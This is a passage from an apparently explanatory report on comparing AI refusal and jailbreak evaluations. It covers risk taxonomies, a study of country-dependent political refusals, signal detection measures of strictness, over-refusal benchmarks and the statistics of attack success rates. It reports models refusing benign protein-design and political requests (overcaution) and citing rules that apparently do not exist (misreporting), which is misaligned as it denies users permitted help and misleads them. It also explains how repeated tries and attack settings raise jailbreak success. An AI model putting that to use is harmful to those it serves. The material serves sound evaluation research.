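The newest shared list comes from industry. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a white paper with a common taxonomy for businesses that use open-weight models (announced in Scovetta's *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, 2026). On 1 December, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, which it developed with Microsoft and NVIDIA. Another 24 named partners support it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias.

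Artificial Analysis released a Safety Index alongside the taxonomy, but the index tests only four of the taxonomy's 15 example risks: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, nuclear and similar weapons. The taxonomy includes bias, but the company deliberately left it out of the index, along with manipulation and ideological preference, because the correct response is a matter of judgement. It also left out data privacy because so much depends on context.

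Even this taxonomy includes an item that Anthropic might not accept. Under cybersecurity it lists "safety policy extraction", which Artificial Analysis plans to test later. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent a closely related act, getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), and it publishes the prompts itself.

### Do refusals follow national law?

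Vendors' policies differ partly because the vendors operate in different countries. Of the companies covered in AIR 2024, only the two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Baidu, had rules on disrupting social order. Many vendors also tell users to obey local law, so the same rule can forbid different things in Bangkok and London.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether laws against criticising the authorities affect what models refuse (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). In March 2026, researchers sent requests to ten models from six companies. They chose five places that actively enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or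 the government as a whole.

Of the seven prompts, two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for content that justified or satirised violence. The researchers switched off the cloud platforms' extra filters, repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address to models hosted mostly in the United States, so the restrictive laws did not obviously apply to the person asking.

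The models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. Refusals of opinion requests were 41% in both groups, and refusals of violent requests were 94% for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones. The average for critical material also conceals large differences between models:

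| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The vendor's home country doesn't explain this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from an American company, had a wider gap than either DeepSeek model, and two Google models behaved quite differently from each other. The models' explanations also didn't match their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes on the grounds that it wouldn't criticise any political leader, but produced all five against each of Donald Trump and King Charles III.

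The study is good evidence that refusals vary with the country under discussion, but weaker evidence that the law is the cause. The ten hand-picked places differ in many ways besides their speech laws. A model might refuse because a flyer could endanger a protester, or because of patterns in its training data. Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The Oversight Board drew no conclusion about the cause.

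The finding still complicates matching vendors' lists. The researchers found no sign that the rules some models cited actually existed. A tester who relied on written policies would miss the difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. One who asked only about American politicians would rank Gemini 3 Pro as much less strict than GPT-5.2, but the order reverses for questions about the restrictive countries.

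### Three ways to compare anyway

One solution is to test only harms that nearly everyone condemns, as the Safety Index does. Vendors are unlikely to claim that their policies permit help with nerve gas, so a failure means roughly the same thing for each of them. Such tests can compare vendors on a minimum level of safety, but they leave out disputed requests, where vendors differ most and customers are most likely to notice. Vendors can also condemn the same harm without agreeing on what it includes. Self-harm is one of the Index's four harms, yet the companies haven't agreed on how to recognise it or respond to it.

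A tester can instead hold each vendor to its own policy. Suppose a test contains 100 requests, all forbidden by vendor X, which refuses 90 of them. Vendor Y forbids only 20 of the requests and refuses exactly those. X scores 90% and Y scores 100% against their own policies, but Y scores 20% against X's policy. The own-policy score shows whether a company keeps its promises, which is useful to a customer with a contract or a regulator investigating a misleading claim. It is nearly useless as a measure of strictness, because a vendor can raise its score by forbidding less. A vague policy, like those that AIR 2024 had to leave out, may be impossible to test.

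The remaining option is to write one policy and apply it to every system. A person could judge the responses, but a classifier that applies the policy can handle thousands of them. The Oversight Board's researchers used this method to identify refusals. They wrote a definition of refusal for each of the seven prompts, refined the definitions on 1,090 human-labelled responses, and gave them to a language model built to apply written policies. On a separate sample of 390 responses, the model's labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

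This makes the boundary the same for every vendor, but someone still has to choose it. The Oversight Board counted a balanced answer as a refusal if the user had demanded a yes or a no. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed on politics, so some of Claude's intended behaviour counts as refusal under this definition. Under a different definition, the 41% refusal rate for opinions might have been much lower, and the models might have ranked differently.

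The classifier's 3% error rate is too small to explain a gap between 14% and 34%, especially as the researchers found no sign that the errors favoured particular models or places. Errors matter more when violations are rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real ones. The error rate could well be higher for judging whether an answer gives dangerous help, which is usually harder than spotting a refusal.

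A common policy is the most useful of the three for a buyer, provided the buyer chooses it. A hospital and a newspaper need different rules on self-harm, and each can apply its own to the same stored responses. A testing organisation that serves many buyers could score every vendor's responses against every vendor's policy. If one system refuses more forbidden requests than another under every policy, the choice of policy hardly matters when comparing the two. If the order changes between policies, the organisation can't honestly publish a single ranking and should name the policy beside each score.

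## What does a refusal rate reveal about strictness?

A refusal rate is the share of test requests that a system declines. Even when a tester holds every system to the same policy, the rate depends on both how ready a system is to refuse and how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. If half of the test requests are harmful, a system that refuses half of them may have refused exactly the harmful ones, or it may have refused at random.

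### Two rates instead of one

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, separates a system's strictness from its ability to distinguish harmful and harmless requests. It requires two refusal rates, *H* for harmful requests and *F* for harmless ones.

The theory treats a system as if it gave each request a suspicion score and refused whenever the score passed a bar. The scores of harmless requests form one bell curve. Those of harmful requests form a second curve of the same width, centred on a higher score. Two numbers then describe the system:

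*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645. The first number, *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves and measures discrimination. The further apart the curves are, the fewer mistakes the system has to make. The second number, *c*, is the position of the bar and measures strictness. When *c* is 0, the bar is halfway between the curves, and a lower *c* means more refusals.

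Youden's *J*, which comes from diagnostic medicine, is *H* − *F*. It is 1 for a system that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a system that refuses both kinds equally often.

Here are two invented systems:

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.29 | 0 | 0.90 |
| System B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.58 | −1.04 | 0.59 |

For System A, *d*′ is 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29. For System B, z(*H*) is 2.326 and z(*F*) is −0.253, so *d*′ is 2.58 and *c* is −1.04. System B is stricter than System A but discriminates worse.

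A tester who used only harmful requests would see B refuse 99% and A refuse 95%, and would prefer B. But if A's developer lowered A's threshold for refusing until it also refused 99% of harmful requests, A would, according to the theory, refuse about 17% of harmless requests, still far fewer than B's 40%. A's *J* would fall from 0.90 to 0.82 even though its discrimination hadn't changed, so *J* also depends partly on strictness.

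An overall refusal rate also depends on the share of test requests that are harmful. If half are harmful, A refuses 50% of all requests and B about 70%. If only 1% are harmful, A refuses about 6% and B about 41%.

The formulas for *d*′ and *c* fail when a system refuses everything or nothing, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. A system that refuses all 100 harmful requests then has an *H* of 0.995, while one that refuses all 15 on a shorter test has a lower *H* of 0.969.

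### Strictness is easier to change than discrimination

Customers can often make a model stricter by editing its system prompt, but this seldom makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. Some included instructions to answer directly where possible, and others to refuse requests that might enable harm.

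All 13 models were stricter under the second kind of prompt than under the first. Leaving aside the effects of the other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in strictness (*c*) but only 8% of the variation in discrimination (*d*′). More explicit prompts also led to more refusals without reliably improving discrimination. The choice of model affected both measures far more than the prompt did. The evidence is much weaker for the leading commercial models, because the researchers tested three of them on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for each open-weight model.

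Many refusal benchmarks seem to measure strictness more than the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and compared the 134 models with complete scores. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. But both sets of scores had negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

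The negative correlations suggest that the models differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. If they had differed mainly in that ability, the models that were better at refusing harmful requests should also have been better at answering harmless ones. Someone who chose a model by its HarmBench score would probably get a stricter model, and perhaps one that annoys users by refusing harmless requests.

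Even benchmarks with the same stated purpose can measure different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that scores on Do-Not-Answer, another test of refusing harmful requests, grouped with scores on a test of truthfulness. A single safety score could not capture the results of the whole suite, as it would have explained only 47% of the variation between models.

### Tests for over-refusal

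Work on over-refusal began with XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues. They wrote 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and showed that models often refused them. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, applied the same idea to 80,000 requests. Among the 32 models tested, those with stronger safety behaviour tended to refuse more harmless requests.

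XSTest has since become too easy to show differences between good models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models and a 450-item version with harmful lookalikes, marks the benchmark as saturated. Researchers still use both tests, but newer tests focus on a particular danger and pair each harmful request with a harmless version.

*FORTRESS* (2025) is a benchmark that covers risks to national security and public safety. It scores each model from 0 to 100 for the danger of its answers and for over-refusal, and lower is better on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for danger and 22 for over-refusal, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 and 0.06. Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark's leaderboard, points out that over-refusal tests are often separate from jailbreak tests. A developer can then improve one score by making the other worse, and people who look at only one score won't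 notice.

### Nineteen models on protein design

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) extends the matching to three versions of every request. It contains 47 such triples, or 141 requests, about using computers to study and design proteins. Within each triple, the task stays the same and only the target changes. In one triple, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to another protein. The target is a human receptor in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates in the dual-use version. The researchers assigned these tiers by fixed rules, using public databases and official lists of dangerous agents.

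In May 2026 the researchers sent each request five times to each of 19 models, with a short system prompt that described the model as a helpful research assistant. Three judge models, from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, labeled each response as full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no usable response, and the majority label counted. The researchers chose judges from companies with no model in the test. When they later added a model from NVIDIA, two judges from other companies scored it.

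Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical requests. In the table, the first *J* compares dual-use requests with benign ones, and the second compares 15 openly harmful requests with the same benign ones.

| Model | Refused overall | Benign | Dual-use | *J*, dual-use | *J*, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
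| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most, but it refused benign requests almost as often as dual-use ones, so a refusal from it is a very weak sign that a request is dangerous. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest *J* of the 19 systems. GPT-5.5 refused fewer borderline requests (52%) than benign ones (58%), which is hard to defend under any policy.

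Grok's first place depends partly on the choice of *J*. Calculated from the same rates, with the correction for perfect scores, *d*′ is about 2.8 for Grok and 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. By that measure, Claude discriminates better but has a much lower threshold for refusing. But this lead depends on treating the five attempts at each of the 47 dual-use requests as 235 separate tests. If each request counts once, the two models are almost level.

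Anthropic's update from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 more than doubled refusals of benign requests, and *J* fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression because the model got no better at refusing dual-use requests. But Opus 4.6 already refused all of them, so the test couldn't have shown an improvement. RefusalBench also doesn't include jailbreaks, which a stricter model might have resisted better. The update was clearly worse for someone working on human proteins.

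Opus 4.8 reversed some of the increase in refusals. On Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which adds later models, it refused 57% of benign requests, compared with 77% for Opus 4.7. Two of the three judges had changed by then, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### The model or the filter?

In RefusalBench, the vendor explained more of the differences in refusal rates than any other factor the researchers examined. For the same task and risk tier, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest. Because the test included only four Anthropic models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78. The researchers detected no effect of the vendor's home region, but they had only one European model.

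The Anthropic figure probably reflects filters as well as the models. The judges gave "safety policy" as the reason for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, which suggests that the refusals were standard messages rather than case-by-case explanations. On the openly harmful requests, all of Anthropic's refusals were notices that a filter had blocked the content.

Whether to count such blocks as refusals depends on what the reader wants to know. RefusalBench counts them, which suits a customer who will use the same API. Ubicloud, a cloud company that compared open and commercial models, leaves them out of its safety score and reports them separately, which suits someone who wants to know how the model itself behaves. The same product can therefore look strict under RefusalBench's rule and permissive under Ubicloud's.

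The researchers also varied the system prompt for five models, on 36 of the requests. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing under three of the four new prompts, but refused 87% under the fourth, which included an instruction to refuse if in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% under every prompt, as would be expected if a filter outside the model determined the refusals. A refusal rate for Nova Pro is therefore a poor guide to how strict it will be in a customer's app, whereas the rate for Opus 4.7 is likely to carry over.

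A refusal rate also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict its structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, although that category contained only three triples. A benchmark with more questions about structure would have made the same models look much less prone to over-refusal.

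### Which refusals were right?

The main weakness of RefusalBench is its assumption that a good model refuses dual-use requests, even though these requests keep a legitimate research setting. In the published example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be a step towards an antidote or a diagnostic test. A laboratory that develops antidotes would count Anthropic's 100% refusal rate as 100% over-refusal, while someone who worries most about misuse might accept it. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the refusals in the two higher tiers were justified, and that experts would have to judge the requests independently.

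The second *J* in the table avoids much of this dispute, since its 15 requests have an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive purpose. It also changes the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of these requests but only 17% of the dual-use ones, so its *J* rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Its low score on the first measure may reflect a decision to help with legitimate research on dangerous agents rather than an inability to recognise danger. GPT-5.4 Mini's *J* falls from 0.379 to 0.064 because it refused only 11% of the openly harmful requests.

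Applied Scientific Intelligence ranks models on its leaderboard by the second *J*, while the paper draws its main conclusions from the first. The second *J* is based on only 15 requests, and outsiders can't easily check the labels because the researchers have withheld the requests' wording for safety reasons.

The paper also defines refusals inconsistently. Its methods section counts direct refusals and unusable responses, but its results count direct and indirect refusals. Under the methods section's definition, Gemini's refusal rate on dual-use requests would be 9% instead of 17%.

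All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence and report that vendors have refused prompts their field considers routine. They therefore have a professional interest in fewer refusals, which may have influenced their choice of tasks and their description of the Opus 4.7 update. They fixed the main requests before testing any model and published them with their code and results, so a sceptic can apply different labels and recalculate the scores.

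### Between refusing and helping

A score with only two outcomes also hides partial help. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview didn't refuse a dual-use request, it usually didn't answer it fully either:

| Model | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | No usable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16% | 64% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 36% | 0% | 5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 96% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

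DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro have almost the same refusal rate, yet R1 withheld something in more than a third of its responses. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of the 18 frontier models (excluding the older Llama 3.3) refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but partially answered at least 10%.

A partial answer isn't necessarily safer. Partial answers range from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a suggestion of harmless reading, and the judges didn't assess how useful they would be to someone with bad intentions. The judges linked only about a third of the partial answers from these nine models to a safety concern. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, such as missing information.

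A more detailed scale can separate some of these cases. Gupta and Tanwisuth put clarifying questions and limited, safe help in separate categories. They note that standard tests often record a clarifying question as a refusal, even though the user may get an answer one message later. When they calculate *d*′, however, they count both kinds of response as non-refusals, so a model that safely redirects someone with a harmful request loses points for not refusing.

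For conversations about suicidal thoughts, *Risk and Refusal* (2026) similarly distinguishes refusing to give harmful help from refusing to engage with a person who wants support.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a single score. It draws on five evaluations, four of which are the company's versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

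The harmless requests concern the same kinds of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't do well just by spotting sensitive topics. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so its labels should be less open to dispute than those in RefusalBench's dual-use tier. But the total score combines strictness and the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with a fifth evaluation, which measures robustness to jailbreaks. Two models could therefore have the same total because one is easy to jailbreak and the other refuses too many harmless questions.

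Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their vendors' own APIs, where filters may block a request before the model answers. It distinguishes these refusals from refusals by the model. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters, since a determined attacker could do the same. The comparison therefore fairly measures what an attacker could get from each model. It is less useful to a hospital that plans to run an open-weight model behind a filter, because the index would understate the strictness of that system.

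The index uses what the company calls a refusal-weighted mean, which gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones. If *w* is the weight on refusals, such a score has the form:

Score = *w* × *H* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *F*)

With equal weights, the score ranks models in the same order as *J*, because it equals (*J* + 1) / 2. Other weights can reverse the ranking. The next table applies two illustrative weights to the benign and dual-use results from RefusalBench. The resulting scores are not Safety Index scores. The last column uses the harmonic mean, which pulls the score towards the lower of the two rates. HiveTrace uses this mean on a leaderboard for filters.

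| Model | Equal weights | 70% on refusals | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 89 | 86 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83 | 90 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 41 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52 | 69 | 16 |

Grok scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 with equal weights, but lower once refusals count for more than about 62% of the score. Kimi also overtakes Gemini as that weight rises, even though Kimi refuses nine in ten benign requests. A system that refused everything would score 70 if refusals had a 70% weight, but 0 under the harmonic mean.

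A buyer can work out a suitable weight from how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the buyer considers answering it 2,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Failures to refuse then matter about twice as much as over-refusals (0.001 × 2,000 against 0.999 × 1), so refusing harmful requests should get about two-thirds of the weight. On these results, that buyer should prefer Claude Opus 4.6. A buyer who considers a harmful answer only 500 times as bad should give refusing harmful requests about one-third of the weight and choose Grok.

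## When can attack success rates be compared between systems?

Two attack success rates are comparable if they represent the same kind of quantity and the test measured that quantity accurately on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity, and show that well-known jailbreak studies have violated both.

### The number and what it estimates

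In a medical trial, 65% of the patients on a new drug might be alive after three years, against 40% of those on the old one. These rates describe only the patients in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate the unknown survival rates among future patients, which statisticians call estimands. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the estimands would be different quantities, two-year and three-year survival, and adding patients would not make the comparison fair.

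An attack success rate is also an estimate. It describes only the goals in the test, but the reader wants to know how likely attacks of this kind are to achieve other goals of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues define that probability with a threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criterion is the rule for which responses count as harmful.
- The distribution of goals is the range of harmful requests that the tester cares about, and how common each kind is.
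- The conditions are what the attackers know about the system, how they reach it and what resources they have.

An attack success rate also depends on how the tester combines several tries into one verdict per goal. A comparison between two systems is conceptually coherent only if such choices are similar enough that the true success probabilities, if known, would support the claim. The comparison also needs valid measurements, which requires the test requests and the judge to reflect the threat model.

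The same test isn't always valid for both systems. If one developer has trained its model on the test's requests, the test measures that model's memory of them but the other model's robustness. The tests don't always have to be identical either. A tester in Canada, for example, could use different requests in English and French under one definition of harm. Some attack tests don't need a success rate, because one confirmed jailbreak proves that a weakness exists.

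### How repeated tries raise the rate

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 1% chance per try and 392 tries, that is 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98.

The figure of 392 comes from a comparison published by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. They reported that their new attack method had a success rate of 0.89 against the model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an older method, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the experimental set-up and found that the two methods had been tested differently. For the new method, Huang's team generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted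 the attack as successful if that response passed the judge. For the older method, they generated one response per request. The 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. The new method may still be better, but these two rates don't show whether it is.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 configurations of the model. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under almost all configurations. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries varied far more, because some configurations raised the chance of success for many requests from near zero to a small one.

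The single-try success rate can't predict the rate after many tries. For example, two hypothetical systems could each have a single-try rate of 1% across 100 goals. On System A, every goal has a 1% chance of success per try. On System B, one goal succeeds every time and the other 99 never do. After 392 tries per goal, about 98% of goals would have succeeded at least once on System A, compared with 1% on System B.

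Repeating an unmodified request can work almost as well as an elaborate attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per goal but giving the unmodified baseline requests only one. The baseline success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries as well, the rate was 83%, close to the 88% for the best jailbreak. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%.

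The number of tries can also change which attack looks strongest. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two methods against a small open-weight model. Under the original rules, the first method had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%. After the researchers changed the number and arrangement of tries, the first had 16% and the second 66%. Because they changed both at once, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

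A tester can avoid some of this by reporting a curve of success against tries. Long curves are expensive, but Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a way to extend short ones. They assume that the chance of success per try varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. The rate after *N* tries then follows from the rate after a smaller number *n*:

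ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*b*

The exponent *b* describes how quickly the success rate rises with extra tries, and the tester estimates it from how the successes are spread over the goals. Two systems might both have a success rate of 40% after 100 tries. If *b* is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other, the formula predicts 70% and 52% after 1,000 tries. In the researchers' experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries based on only 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula treats the tries as independent, so it would overstate the risk from a vendor that closes an account after the first few dozen harmful requests.

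Attackers can also vary the settings of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports results for one attack run with 36 settings against the open-weight model Mistral-7B. The best setting succeeded on 81% of the requests, and the average over all settings was 16%. The attack succeeded on every request under at least one setting, so the combined rate was 100%. All three rates are correct, but if one vendor published the average and another the combined rate, the first vendor's system would look about six times as robust even if their results were identical.

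### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

The 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them, and with up to 94% in some categories. These rates are not necessarily alarming, because some of the requests are mild. One in the adult content category, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

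Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities, and contrasted these with OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, been borderline for seven and been clearly allowed for two. Many of the requests asked whether the model was able to do something forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular groups, without asking it to do so.

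Bad test items inflate attack success rates and also favor systems that over-refuse. If 40 of 100 test requests are harmless, a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. A system that refuses the 60 harmful requests and answers the other 40 has a rate of 40%, although it made no mistakes.

Comparing attack success rates across harm categories is also risky, because testers rarely match the difficulty of requests between them. A system with a 60% rate for adult content and 20% for hacking may have faced milder requests about adult content.

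A model can give a harmless answer to a harmful question, so even a correct label on the request doesn't show whether the exchange was harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), labels on the requests matched an AI judge's labels on the full exchanges in only 63% of 1,050 cases.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a real success or raise a false alarm. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. If *a* is the true success probability, the average single-try rate that the test will report is:

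E(ASR) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Suppose two systems are equally robust, with *a* = 0.10, and a judge catches 90% of real successes on both. The judge's false positive rate is 0.02 on the first system. It is 0.15 on the second because that system tends to discuss a dangerous topic at length while declining to help, and the judge more often mistakes such responses for successful attacks.

| | Real successes counted | False alarms | Reported rate |
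|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.9 × 0.10 = 9.0% | 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Second system | 0.9 × 0.10 = 9.0% | 0.15 × 0.90 = 13.5% | 22.5% |

The second system looks more than twice as easy to break, but only because of the judge. The problem gets worse as systems improve. If every attack failed, the reported success rates would still be 2% and 15%.

A judge can distort the comparison even when it scores both systems and is equally accurate on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The reported success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

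A tester who knows both error rates can undo the bias by solving the formula for *a*:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second system, (0.225 − 0.15) / (0.9 − 0.15) = 0.10, which is the true rate. To measure the judge's performance on each system, the tester first needs people to check a sample of that system's responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each system.

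Repeated tries make false alarms more likely, just as they make real successes more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, then 392 tries per goal against a perfectly robust system will produce at least one "success" for 98% of the goals.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this happens in practice. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Other well-known judges classified these responses with an average accuracy only slightly better than chance. The sample excluded responses that the first judge had passed as safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to recognise, so judges would do better on a complete test. But a test that counts the best of many tries relies on flagged responses like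 these.

### How far judges disagree

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under one attack. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and found 48 successes, a rate of 4.6%. The table shows four of the judges, with rates calculated from the paper's counts:

| Judge | Reported rate | Successes found, out of 48 | False alarms |
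|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 27 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 5.6% | 13 | 45 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 45 | 20 |
| Matching refusal phrases | 6.5% | 41 | 27 |

OpenAI's moderation service came closest to the human rate but missed 35 of the 48 successes. Its false alarms happened to nearly offset those misses. A judge can therefore get the total right while being wrong about most individual responses, and its errors might not cancel out on another system.

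Two of the judges gave opposite rankings of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's service gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed almost no difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's service flagged Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

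Some disagreements come from different success criteria rather than errors. The annotator counted instructions for weapons or hacking as a success even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if someone might believe it. Another researcher could reasonably choose differently, and few researchers say what they chose. Of 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left it to the judge. The success rate also depends on the scoring threshold. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes, but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

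The same attack can get very different success rates from different judges. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack method at 96.0% with a judge that checked only for refusal phrases, and at 2.7% with a language model that rated answers on whether they were specific and convincing. The method ranked first of eight with the first judge and last with the second. On one of the target models, 31 of the 50 final responses only restated the request, which neither refuses it nor helps with it.

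Newer judges still disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released judges gave some models success rates that differed by about 30%. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured agreement among three judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values from 0.47 to 0.66. The judges' average success rates were fairly similar, between 14% and 20%, but each judge was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm.

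Human annotators don't provide a fixed standard either. Of the 1,050 exchanges in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one human annotator marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. The AI judge marked 163, and agreed with the first annotator more than the second annotator did.

### What a clean result shows

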